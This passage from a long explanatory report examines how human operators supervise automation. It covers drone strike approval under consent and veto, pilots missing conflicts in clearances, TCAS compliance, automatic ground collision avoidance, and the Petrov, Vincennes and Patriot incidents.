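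| The operator had not noticed the problem | 63% | 72% |

Most of the delay thus came from problems that operators apparently hadn't noticed, and sessions with more of this delay tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.89). But the researchers could not observe attention directly. They assumed that operators were attending to whichever drone they had selected with the mouse, and they counted a delay as unnoticed if it fitted neither of the other explanations. If an operator was worrying about a drone without having selected it, that delay would have been counted as unnoticed too. The 63% and 72% may therefore include some hesitation, but how much is unknown.

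Some overloaded operators coped by ignoring part of their job. One lost track of a drone, which circled a target for more than seven minutes and missed the three targets remaining on its route, but she kept two other drones close to their best possible routes. Another operator tried to manage all four drones at once and did worse. Ignoring a drone was fairly safe here because it could not fire without the operator. Under the super-active system, the neglected drone would have kept attacking the targets left on its list.

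### Consent and veto with several drones

Cummings and Mitchell treat their active group as the closest match to management by consent, and say that this form of consent produced the worst performance. But the active software only recommended changes to the schedule. The operator then had to request the change, arm the weapon and fire it herself. The experiment therefore did not compare an operator who must approve a strike with one who must veto it.

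Ruff and colleagues came closer to that comparison in two experiments for the US Air Force. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes both. In the 2002 experiment, people controlled one, two or four simulated drones by hand, under consent, or under exception. Under consent, operators destroyed the most targets per missile fired and their drones took the least damage. Operators understood the situation best under consent and worst under exception.

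However, when the software was right 95% of the time, operators under consent reported a higher workload than those under exception, because they double-checked its proposals. Those under exception apparently settled for results that were good enough. This is better evidence than the two wrong strikes in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment that a veto arrangement can make people check less. But the ratio of targets to missiles does not show how often operators failed to stop a wrong action, or whether they noticed it was wrong.

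In the second experiment, in 2004, consent was no longer significantly better than veto. The software now proposed new routes and identified targets for two or four drones. Participants made little use of it under either arrangement, though they used it somewhat more when time was short. As at Shannon, the difference between consent and veto may not have mattered much because the default seldom decided the outcome.

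However, operators' reported workload rose with time pressure under exception but stayed about the same under consent. The researchers had expected the opposite, since the veto arrangement was supposed to relieve busy operators. This is possibly because an operator who wants to check every proposal under exception has to finish before the system acts, while under consent she can leave a proposal unanswered without worrying that it will go ahead.

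Reviews disagree about whether consent was superior in the second experiment. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) cites both experiments as showing that it was. Cummings and Mitchell and Chen and colleagues report no such advantage in the second. It is more likely that consent was superior only in the first, because the latter two reviews describe the experiments in detail, while the 2007 paper makes only a general statement.

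Requiring the operator's consent does not prevent wrong strikes either. In a 2006 project by Dunlap and colleagues, which Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also describe, unmanned combat aircraft proposed a plan and the operator could accept it, reject it or submit another. Operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation they killed more non-targets. Nothing happened until the operator approved a plan, so these errors can't have been caused by a veto window expiring.

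### Trusting an aid that is usually right

Cummings already had reason to expect automation bias from her 2004 work on redirecting missiles in flight. According to a summary by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, that work found that people were likely to approve a computer's recommendations even when the system was unreliable. In a related experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, described by Chen and colleagues, operators had to choose quickly which missile to send to a new target. They often chose one that would do the job but was not the best available. Approving a recommendation that looks good enough is a similar shortcut, which saves time when the recommendation is sound but misses flaws that only a closer look would reveal.

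Distraction by instant messages may help explain the wrong strikes with the four drones. In another of Cummings's 2004 studies in missile control, instant messages drew operators' attention away from their missiles, and the operators had a poorer grasp of the situation when they turned back to the missiles. In the drone experiment, cancellations arrived in the same chat window as routine questions from commanders. Red text and a warning sound were meant to make the cancellations stand out, but an operator still had to read the message, remember the target and find the right drone.

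Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) studied people choosing targets with an imperfect aid. Reliable support improved their performance. But Chen and colleagues cite the experiment, along with other work, as evidence that people depend more on an aid's wrong recommendations when the aid is highly accurate, because they think it is unlikely to mislead them. This is a sensible way to divide attention, since checking an aid that is nearly always right usually finds nothing, but people are then unlikely to look for its rare errors.

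Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments and found that people did worse with an aid that was less than about 70% reliable than with no aid. The exact threshold will depend on the task and on how well people perform alone. The finding suggests that people can't simply discard the bad advice and keep the good, since otherwise even a poor aid would do them little harm.

Whether people defer to an aid can also depend on when they see its answer. In one experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants looked for a target and decided before the aid gave its answer. They tended to stick with their decision even when the aid would have served them better. In a related experiment, the aid's answer appeared together with the scene, and participants tended to rely on it too much. Chen and colleagues suggest that both groups were saving effort. A person who has already decided must reconsider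 to take advice into account, whereas accepting advice that is there from the start saves her from working out an answer.

In a veto window, an operator who sees a recommended strike before she has examined the target is in the same position as the participants who relied too much on the aid. Asking for her own judgement first would make her more independent, but it might also make her reject good advice. In work by Beck and colleagues, participants knew that a target-detection aid was better than they were, but 84% still tended to overrule it, apparently to keep control of the decision.

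### Checking takes time

In later Air Force experiments, people again checked their software carefully. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, review several experiments in which one person supervised simulated drones. In the first, participants planned routes for one drone or three with different amounts of automation. They took longer when the automation was high, because it gave them more to check and they spent time verifying its suggestions, knowing it was imperfect. Ruff and Calhoun recommend that the software explain the reasons for its suggestions efficiently.

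In two further experiments, participants divided new jobs among the drones and then planned routes to match. The researchers automated each task either a little or a lot. In the first experiment, participants finished both tasks faster when the levels of automation were similar than when they differed widely. In the second, participants had more work and again performed better across several tasks when the levels were similar. Ruff and Calhoun think people given mixed levels sometimes lost track of what the software was doing and what it had left to them.

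An operator with a veto window could make the same mistake. If route changes need her approval but strikes go ahead unless she vetoes them, she may leave a firing box unanswered because she thinks the strike also needs her approval. Her silence would then look like agreement or inattention.

Workload could partly explain why participants in the routing experiment checked carefully while the operators accepted whatever their combat aircraft proposed. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied too much on automation when they had several tasks to do, but not when they had only one. In their first experiment with linked tasks, Ruff and Calhoun's participants reported a fairly low workload, which may have left them time to check.

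## Airline and fighter pilots: missed conflicts, collision warnings and automatic recovery

Airline pilots approve a computer's plans many times in a flight, often while busy with something else. During a descent, a controller sends them clearances, which are instructions to fly to a certain height, at a certain speed or along a certain route. A pilot usually enters each clearance into the flight management computer, and the autopilot carries it out. Controllers can also send clearances as digital messages, which some cockpits load into the computer automatically, so the pilot only has to approve them. This is called management by consent if the aircraft does nothing new until the pilot approves.

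### Approving a plan without noticing what is wrong with it

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots notice a problem in a plan they are about to approve. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents and responded to a series of clearances. Each descent contained a different conflict, which the pilots had to find for themselves.

The conflicts were of two kinds, which Olson and Sarter define in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is at fault. It may break a regulation or be impossible to follow, like an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is fine, but the automation does less or more than the pilot expects, or carries it out in a way the pilot doesn't want.

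The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. The abstract of the 2001 paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

Automation can do more than a pilot expects. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes flight computers that delete all stored height restrictions when a pilot selects a different runway. The designers assumed that the pilot would want a new descent plan, since a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if she is only moving to a parallel runway, the controller still expects her to keep to the old restrictions. Pilots often don't notice the deletion, and the aircraft then misses a height the controller assigned.

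Olson explains that pilots in automated cockpits mostly check for what they expect to see, instead of scanning all the instruments in turn as they used to. This habit should reveal when the automation does too little, because the thing they are looking for isn't there, but it gives them no reason to look in the right place when the automation does something extra. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the evidence of an error still missed it, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

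Automatic loading of clearances caused a further problem in a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment. Pilots with this feature knew less about the current state of their own aircraft and were less likely to notice an instruction to descend to an altitude above them. When the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded late or tackled the wrong problem, such as trying to fix an autopilot they presumed to be faulty. A pilot who enters the new altitude by hand has another chance to compare it with the current one. Removing that step saves time before she approves the plan, but she may lose that time later working out what went wrong.

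*Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (Olson, 1999) reports that high trust in air traffic control and low trust in the automation both contributed to poor detection of conflicts. Too much trust in the automation therefore doesn't seem to explain the missed conflicts. Perhaps pilots who distrust the automation use it less and so have a weaker idea of what it will do next, even though one would expect them to check more carefully.

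A pilot's consent therefore doesn't guarantee that she has judged the plan. She can approve what she thinks the automation will do without realizing that the actual plan conflicts with her judgement. Giving her more time to respond would help only if she used it to check for such a conflict.

In the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, which Olson recounts, the crew missed a conflict and then responded late. They had accepted an unexpected change of approach and were short of time. The controller cleared them to a point called Rozo, and they entered "R", which the computer matched to a radio beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost all the way round while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise they were going the wrong way, and the aircraft hit the terrain.

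Pilots can also notice a conflict and be unable to end it. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 accidentally switched on the mode for abandoning a landing. The pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot raised the nose, and the design at the time did not let them override it by pushing against the controls. They never worked out what the autopilot was doing. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. Taking over by hand is seldom the main difficulty, according to another study that Olson cites. More than 75% of the problems that pilots in that study reported with overriding automation were about reprogramming it.

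### Quick to refuse a faulty clearance

Pilots seem to be much more willing to refuse a clearance when they have nothing else to do. Gallimore, Munoz and colleagues (2013), in *Recommendations Supporting Development of Flight Deck DataComm Text and Graphic Display Evaluation*, tested 66 pilots at a computer screen. Each pilot studied a flight plan and a map, then accepted or rejected a clearance. Half of the clearances were acceptable, and the rest had a fault, such as directing the aircraft to a point it had already passed.

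The clearances had between one and nine elements, such as a height or a position. Pilots took more time and made more errors with longer clearances. Showing the new route on the map beside the text made pilots faster when a clearance had three or more elements, probably because they no longer had to picture the route themselves. Adding a separate diagram of the aircraft's height made them slower.

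Correctly rejecting a clearance was always faster than correctly accepting one, whereas the Shannon controllers had been slower to reject advice than to accept it. This may be because a pilot can reject a clearance as soon as she finds one fault, but has to check every element before she can safely accept it. At Shannon every solution was safe, so a controller who rejected one had to decide that she would prefer something else. If this is right, operators will often refuse an obviously wrong recommendation quickly, and will run out of time mainly on recommendations whose faults are hard to find or a matter of judgement.

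With the nine-element clearance, pilots rejected 94% of the faulty versions but accepted only 46% of the sound ones. They evidently tended to refuse clearances they found too complicated. Refusing had no consequences at a desk, but in flight it requires another exchange with the controller while the aircraft keeps moving. The pilots also had no aircraft to fly, and their instructions told them what sort of faults to look for.

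### Two instructions over Überlingen

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates whether any is getting dangerously close. It first gives a general warning. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The calculation assumes that a pilot begins to respond about five seconds after the first resolution advisory appears.

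In most airliners the pilot has to fly the manoeuvre herself, which puts TCAS at about level 4 on the ten-level scale. If she does nothing, the aircraft stays on course towards the other one.

In 2002 a DHL cargo plane and a Russian-built charter plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany. Fortune (2015) gives the death toll as 71. The air traffic controller had told the charter crew to descend, but their TCAS issued a command to climb. They followed the controller, while the cargo crew followed their own TCAS and also descended.

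A crew in this position can't choose well just by judging which instruction looks better, because the result depends on what the other crew does. If the other crew is following TCAS, a crew that goes against it will move in the same direction as the other aircraft. Either instruction might have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same source, but they had no shared rule about which source to follow.

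When TCAS and a controller give conflicting instructions, the rule today is to follow TCAS. According to OPSGROUP's summary of the position of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, a crew that receives an advisory must follow it unless doing so would put the aircraft in greater danger, such as from high ground or a stall. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, also requires an immediate response.

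### How often pilots follow the collision warning

A rule made in advance spares pilots from having to choose between the controller's instructions and the machine's in a few seconds, but it doesn't ensure that they follow the machine's. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, measured pilots' compliance from radar recordings. Its *TCAS pilot compliance assessment* (2020) covered 365 days and about nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace.

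Eight seconds after the first advisory, only 38% of responses were correct, according to FlightGlobal. Another 33% went in the opposite direction, and nearly 24% were classed as "not followed", which includes pilots who moved the right way but climbed or descended too slowly. Most of the remaining 5% were presumably pilots who overdid the manoeuvre, for whom Eurocontrol had a separate category. Eurocontrol concludes in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (2022) that pilots often do not fly the advisories correctly.

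Some pilots who appeared to disobey an advisory may only have been slow to respond. An aircraft that is descending when its crew is told to climb will keep descending until the pilot acts, so after eight seconds a slow pilot might look the same on radar as one who chose the wrong direction. Pilots did comply better with some types of advisory when these lasted twelve seconds or more, which would fit this explanation, but the longer advisories may also have come from different situations.

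Delay is a less convincing explanation for pilots' failure to follow the simplest instructions, "climb" and "descend". Compliance with these never exceeded 30%, however long they lasted. About half of the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even though the researchers allowed a generous margin, and up to 22% moved in the opposite direction.

Radar recordings show what an aircraft did but not why. The pilot may have misread the display, obeyed a controller, or seen the other aircraft through the window and judged it safe. Only the last two would be disagreements like the one at Überlingen. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol also described its study as "not well placed" to determine directly whether failing to follow the warnings makes flying less safe.

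Other estimates of the share of advisories that pilots did not follow range from 1% to 35%, according to *TCAS RA Survey*. This range prompted a voluntary survey that drew 3,800 responses from 90 countries. Fortune describes an earlier Eurocontrol study of more than 800 flights, in which roughly 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action after a warning and 36% failed to do so after a follow-up warning. None of these incidents led to an accident.

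The international federations of pilots and controllers saw the radar results as consistent with earlier studies, and they called the trend alarming in IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!* But in the radar study 62% of responses were not correct, compared with roughly 25% in the study that Fortune describes. Much of that gap probably comes from how strictly each study defined a correct response, so it isn't good evidence that pilots had become far less compliant.

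Some advisories may also seem pointless to the crew. Olszta and Olson, in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, note that TCAS can issue them when controllers are keeping aircraft a normal and safe distance apart vertically. For example, an aircraft may be climbing fast towards a height just below another aircraft. The pilot knows she is about to level off, but TCAS may project that she will keep climbing. IATA recommends climbing or descending at no more than 1,500 feet per minute in the last 1,000 feet before the assigned height, which should reduce such alerts. This seems better than letting pilots decide which alerts are real, since they would have only a few seconds.

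According to 50SkyShades, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 airliners to fly the advisory without any action by the pilot, partly because it worried that pilots would react too slowly or incorrectly.

### Recovering at the last moment

The US Air Force uses a similar default to keep its fighters from hitting the ground. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost their sense of which way is up or blacked out from a hard turn. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Air Force had tried warnings, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to one. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, add that warnings are prone to false alarms, and that pilots may not recognise them or may make the wrong manoeuvre.

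The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over the controls to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground. It uses satellite navigation and a digital terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead, and works out from the aircraft's performance when a recovery would have to begin. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by then, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, so she feels five times her normal weight. It then returns control to her. She can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off.

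The designers struggled most with how long the software should wait before starting a recovery. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose, and a recovery that began too early would interfere with their work. Earlier projects had defined "too early" by height above the ground, but the Auto GCAS team defined it by time. To find the limit, the team ran flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain under different conditions and pulled up as late as they comfortably could. The pilots then rated their anxiety so that the researchers could tell whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended.

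This gave the team two points in time: when pilots would stop regarding an automatic recovery as a nuisance, and the last moment at which the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground. Lyons and colleagues call the interval between them the nuisance budget. As an invented example, if pilots would resent any recovery that began more than seven seconds before impact, and any that began less than five seconds before impact would fail, the software would have a two-second budget in which to act. The method works only if the first point comes before the second. Otherwise, any recovery early enough to save the pilots would also annoy them.

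For collisions with the ground, this avoids the supervisor's dilemma of stepping in too early to justify it or too late to help. It also makes the pilot's inaction informative, unlike that of an operator who lets a countdown run out. A fighter pilot who is still diving after the point where the test pilots would have pulled up has probably blacked out, become disoriented or failed to see the ground. The right response is the same in each case, so the software doesn't have to identify the cause.

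The designers' first aim was to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, their second was not to interfere with the mission, and their third was to avoid collisions. This order makes sense even for a system meant to prevent crashes, because pilots can switch it off, and it cannot protect them when it is off.

### Saves, forecasts and trust

Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop Auto GCAS, credits it with saving twelve F-16s and thirteen pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The company's page is undated but refers to June 2019 as in the future, so the count probably covers about five years. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives eleven aircraft and twelve pilots. In one case a student passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre. The system began to pull the aircraft up, and the student woke in time to help. The U.S. Air Force was still expanding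 and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

These numbers are higher than planners had expected. Before the system entered service, DefenceTalk reported a projection that it would save fourteen F-16s and ten people over the rest of the F-16's life. By Lockheed Martin's count, it had saved more than ten people within a few years. The projection may have been too cautious, or the count may include pilots who would have recovered on their own.

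Deciding whether an incident counts as a save requires judging what would have happened without the system, which is easy if the pilot was unconscious and harder if she was awake. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing* describes three incidents with the F-22, another fighter, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counted only one.

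The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. Lyons and colleagues describe this figure as a design goal based on past accidents, so it isn't a success rate measured in service. A full assessment would also include how often the system pulled up when it shouldn't have, which a count of saves leaves out.

Pilots resisted the automatic recovery system for years. According to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air-safety investigators, engineers had been working on it since 1983 or earlier, and it met "fierce resistance" despite the lives it might save. Some of that resistance may have been reasonable, even though it looks like algorithm aversion. A pilot who is flying low on purpose has good reason to object to software that might take the controls at the wrong moment, at least until someone shows her that it won't.

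Lyons and colleagues interviewed fifteen test pilots about why they trusted the automatic recovery system. The most important factor was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and they liked that it made the same wings-level pull-up they had learned in training. They could tell when the system was about to act because two arrowheads on the display in front of them move toward each other as the aircraft nears the point of recovery.

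These were experimental test pilots who knew the system well, and they were explaining their trust in hindsight. Ordinary squadron pilots might see it differently, so Ho, Sadler and colleagues began interviewing F-16 pilots in the field for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017). According to a presentation to the National Academies, about 500 F-16 pilots were sampled between 2015 and 2018.

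Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that those who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The arrowheads could encourage this, because they show how close to the ground a pilot can go before the system takes over. The 98% goal assumes that pilots fly as they did before they had Auto GCAS. If they take more risks, past accidents will be a poor guide to how many crashes the system prevents.

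### When a fixed rule makes sense

Auto GCAS and TCAS both have rules, set in advance, for what should happen when the pilot and the system disagree. The case for such rules is strongest for Auto GCAS. It only has to calculate whether the aircraft will hit the ground and whether a pull-up will still avoid it, and engineers could test both calculations in flight. Recovering automatically is also a fairly safe default, because an unnecessary recovery usually interrupts flying for a few seconds, while a missed one may kill the pilot.

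The rule for TCAS depends less on the machine being right every time. A crew might occasionally think of a better manoeuvre than the one TCAS recommends, but the other crew can't know that, and if both crews follow their own judgement, they may choose the same direction. The task is again narrow, and the manoeuvre is usually a modest change in height. The exceptions for terrain and stalls cover the main cases in which obeying would be more dangerous than the risk of collision with the other aircraft. The low compliance in Europe is a weakness in how pilots carry out the rule, and gives some support to Airbus's decision to automate the response.

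This argument is much harder to make for the clearances in Olson and Sarter's experiment. Whether a descent plan is right depends on the controller's intentions, the traffic and the regulations, and the flight computer has only some of that information. If the computer always prevailed, it would carry out the plans containing the conflicts that the pilots missed. Requiring pilots' consent at least gives them a chance to stop a bad plan, but they need a display that shows what the automation is about to change, including anything they didn't ask for.

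A decision to fire a weapon differs from an automatic pull-up in a more basic way, because the machine has to identify a target as well as calculate a path. Engineers can measure an aircraft's height above a mountain, but even the people who know most about a distant radar contact may be unsure what it is. Air defence may also have no safe default, since holding fire can let a missile through and firing can bring down an airliner.

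## Air defence and missile-warning crews in 1983, 1988 and 2003

Missile-warning and air-defence crews seldom see the object itself, and they may have a minute to decide whether a symbol and some numbers represent a missile, a fighter, an airliner or an equipment fault. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false missile alarm. In 1988 the crew of an American warship shot down an airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets. The records only partly support the common view that the first case shows a person overruling a machine, the second a person ignoring one and the third a person trusting one too much.

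### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the computer raised an alarm for several missiles launched from the United States. He checked for visual confirmation of a launch, decided the alarm was false and reported this to a higher command centre. Podvig (2025) gives this outline in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* but warns that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are virtually nonexistent. Historians have to work from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

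Most of the familiar details come from what Petrov said years later. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, cites a newspaper report from 1999, sixteen years after the alarm. Petrov recalled that the crew spent fifteen seconds in shock, and Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013) reports that he decided in under five minutes. He told RFE/RL of "a funny feeling in my gut". The Arms Control Association quotes a more deliberate reason, that nobody starts a war with only five missiles, and Chatham House adds that he knew from experience how patchy the warning system was. These accounts may all be true, but Petrov turned out to be right and told the story many times, so he may well have remembered his reasons as clearer than they were.

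Accounts also differ on what Petrov did. The Arms Control Association says he defied protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Podvig and Chatham House say he passed it on as a false alarm. According to Daily Kos, the computer had already alerted the General Staff automatically because it showed five missiles rather than one, and Podvig thinks the most serious alarms may have gone to the General Staff automatically. If so, Petrov could tell his superiors that the alarm was false but couldn't have kept it from them.

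Petrov's silence would not have launched anything either. In Podvig's reconstruction, a validated alarm at the General Staff would have led to a conference call between political and military leaders. They could then have issued a preliminary command, which would have opened the channels for a launch order without ordering a launch. After that, the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before the leaders decided whether to fire. A launch therefore required consent, while the alarm worked more like management by exception, because it stood until somebody challenged it. The danger was that leaders would have received an unquestioned alarm during a very tense autumn, and Podvig notes that the threshold for a preliminary command was not prohibitively high.

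Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. RFE/RL states as fact that a satellite registered reflections from cloud tops as a launch and that the software failed to filter them out. According to a technical analysis on armscontrol.ru, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up near the autumn equinox so that clouds reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The analysis presents this as an inference. It adds that the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup the next year, which is consistent with that explanation.

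Petrov correctly rejected a machine's warning. But he had a larger margin for error than the popular story suggests, because other command centres would have assessed the same alarm and Soviet strategy assumed that enough missiles would survive an attack to retaliate. A captain whose ship may be about to be hit has a much smaller margin for error.

### The USS *Vincennes* in 1988

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radars, computers and displays that tracks aircraft and guides missiles. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used, and flew towards the ship. Seven minutes later the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the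 Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony. Distances in the table are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What the Aegis tapes show | What the crew did or said |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft detected at 47 miles | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing | An operator reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
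| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | The captain holds fire |
| 10:23 | 15 miles, 11,000 feet, climbing | Reports of falling altitude reach the captain, who decides to fire |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | The missiles leave the ship |

Captain Will Rogers first heard the aircraft described as a threat about three minutes and forty seconds before he decided to fire. For most of that time he was directing the fight with the boats. A round had jammed in one of the ship's two guns, and the hard turns needed to keep the other pointed at the boats threw books and loose equipment around the room.

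Rogers had to turn a key to fire, so doing nothing would have spared the airliner. He did let the aircraft cross the 20-mile line, partly because it wasn't emitting a fighter's radar signals. But the crew had assumed by default that the aircraft was an enemy, and that classification would stand until somebody showed otherwise. The ship sent repeated radio warnings, and the crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. The investigation concluded that the airline pilot, who was busy climbing and talking to air traffic control, probably wasn't listening to the distress frequency. It also found that the wording of such warnings left pilots unsure which aircraft the ship meant.

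Recent experience also gave sailors reason to expect a warplane. In the month before, US ships in the region had challenged 150 contacts by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A sailor who considered all the air traffic over the Gulf would have expected an airliner instead, because more than a thousand commercial flights crossed it every week.

#### Did the crew reject a correct machine?

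In their 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn and colleagues treat the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 as a case of bias against automation, and write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. Aegis did show the aircraft climbing, but Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The Aegis tapes show that the airliner answered the ship's electronic identification signals with a code in Mode III, which both civilian and Iranian military aircraft used. The crew therefore had no correct recommendation to reject, though the figures from Aegis should have made them doubt their own conclusion.

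The mistaken identification began with an identification device separate from the main Aegis computer. An operator selected the airliner on this device as the plane left the runway, and kept it selected for almost ninety seconds. The device did not follow the aircraft automatically, so it kept receiving signals from the distance of the airport. It picked up a military (Mode II) code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, and the Aegis computer never recorded it for the airliner.

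The crew accepted one device's reading too readily and overlooked the figures on another, so this doesn't look like general distrust of machines. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone, but that doesn't mean Rogers considered the data and disbelieved them.

#### The display and the stress

The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude. They had to read it from a smaller readout at their consoles, and Rogers usually left that to people he considered better trained. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, criticised the officer who advised Rogers on air threats for passing on the reports of a descent without glancing at the readout in front of him. The officer testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Investigators could not recover what he or Rogers had called up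 on their consoles, so the account of what they viewed there depends on testimony.

The reports of a descent came mainly from a petty officer whose readout should have shown a climb. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that once he was sure an F-14 was attacking, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The investigation also offers simpler explanations, that he may have called out the shrinking distance and others heard it as altitude, or that he may have confused the two numbers on his screen. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty said only that stress "may have played a major role". Some memories were unreliable. One supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as it fell.

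One officer noticed that the aircraft was climbing slowly, jumped up and told Rogers that it was possibly commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but apparently nobody followed up on the warning. Crist notes that Rogers practised "command by negation", under which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects. This resembles management by exception, but with subordinates rather than software acting by default. The F-14 label stood because nobody with authority overturned it, and Rogers had little attention to spare for doing so during the fight with the boats.

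The senior officers who reviewed these findings disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, since the aircraft was close, silent and still approaching. Of the three explanations, a poor display has the strongest support, because anyone can check what the screens could show. Stress is plausible, but its effects are hard to separate from ordinary mishearing. The explanation that the crew rejected a correct machine has the least support.

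### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In its semi-automatic mode, the software identifies threats and an operator authorises each shot (management by consent). In its automatic mode, the software fires unless an operator intervenes (management by exception). Operators can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes how the Army came to rely on Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked with the system since the late 1970s. The engineers had adapted the mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. At first the Army told crews not to use the mode. Crews then used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and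 the Army was so pleased with the results that it came to trust the mode, while cutting the training and experience of the people supervising it. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished paper in 1992.

#### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their display for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming towards them. They sent an electronic identification signal and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing the Tornado's two crew members.

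The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists what had gone wrong before that minute. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered many types from around the world, not just Iraq's, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. However, the inquiry thought the Tornado's equipment had probably lost power, in which case it would presumably not have answered in that mode either. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

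The inquiry also found that the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Hesitating until the time ran out would therefore probably have saved the aircraft if the battery was in semi-automatic mode, as the ministry's description of a crew that decided and then launched suggests. Hawley, however, traces both 2003 shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which the same hesitation would have let the system fire.

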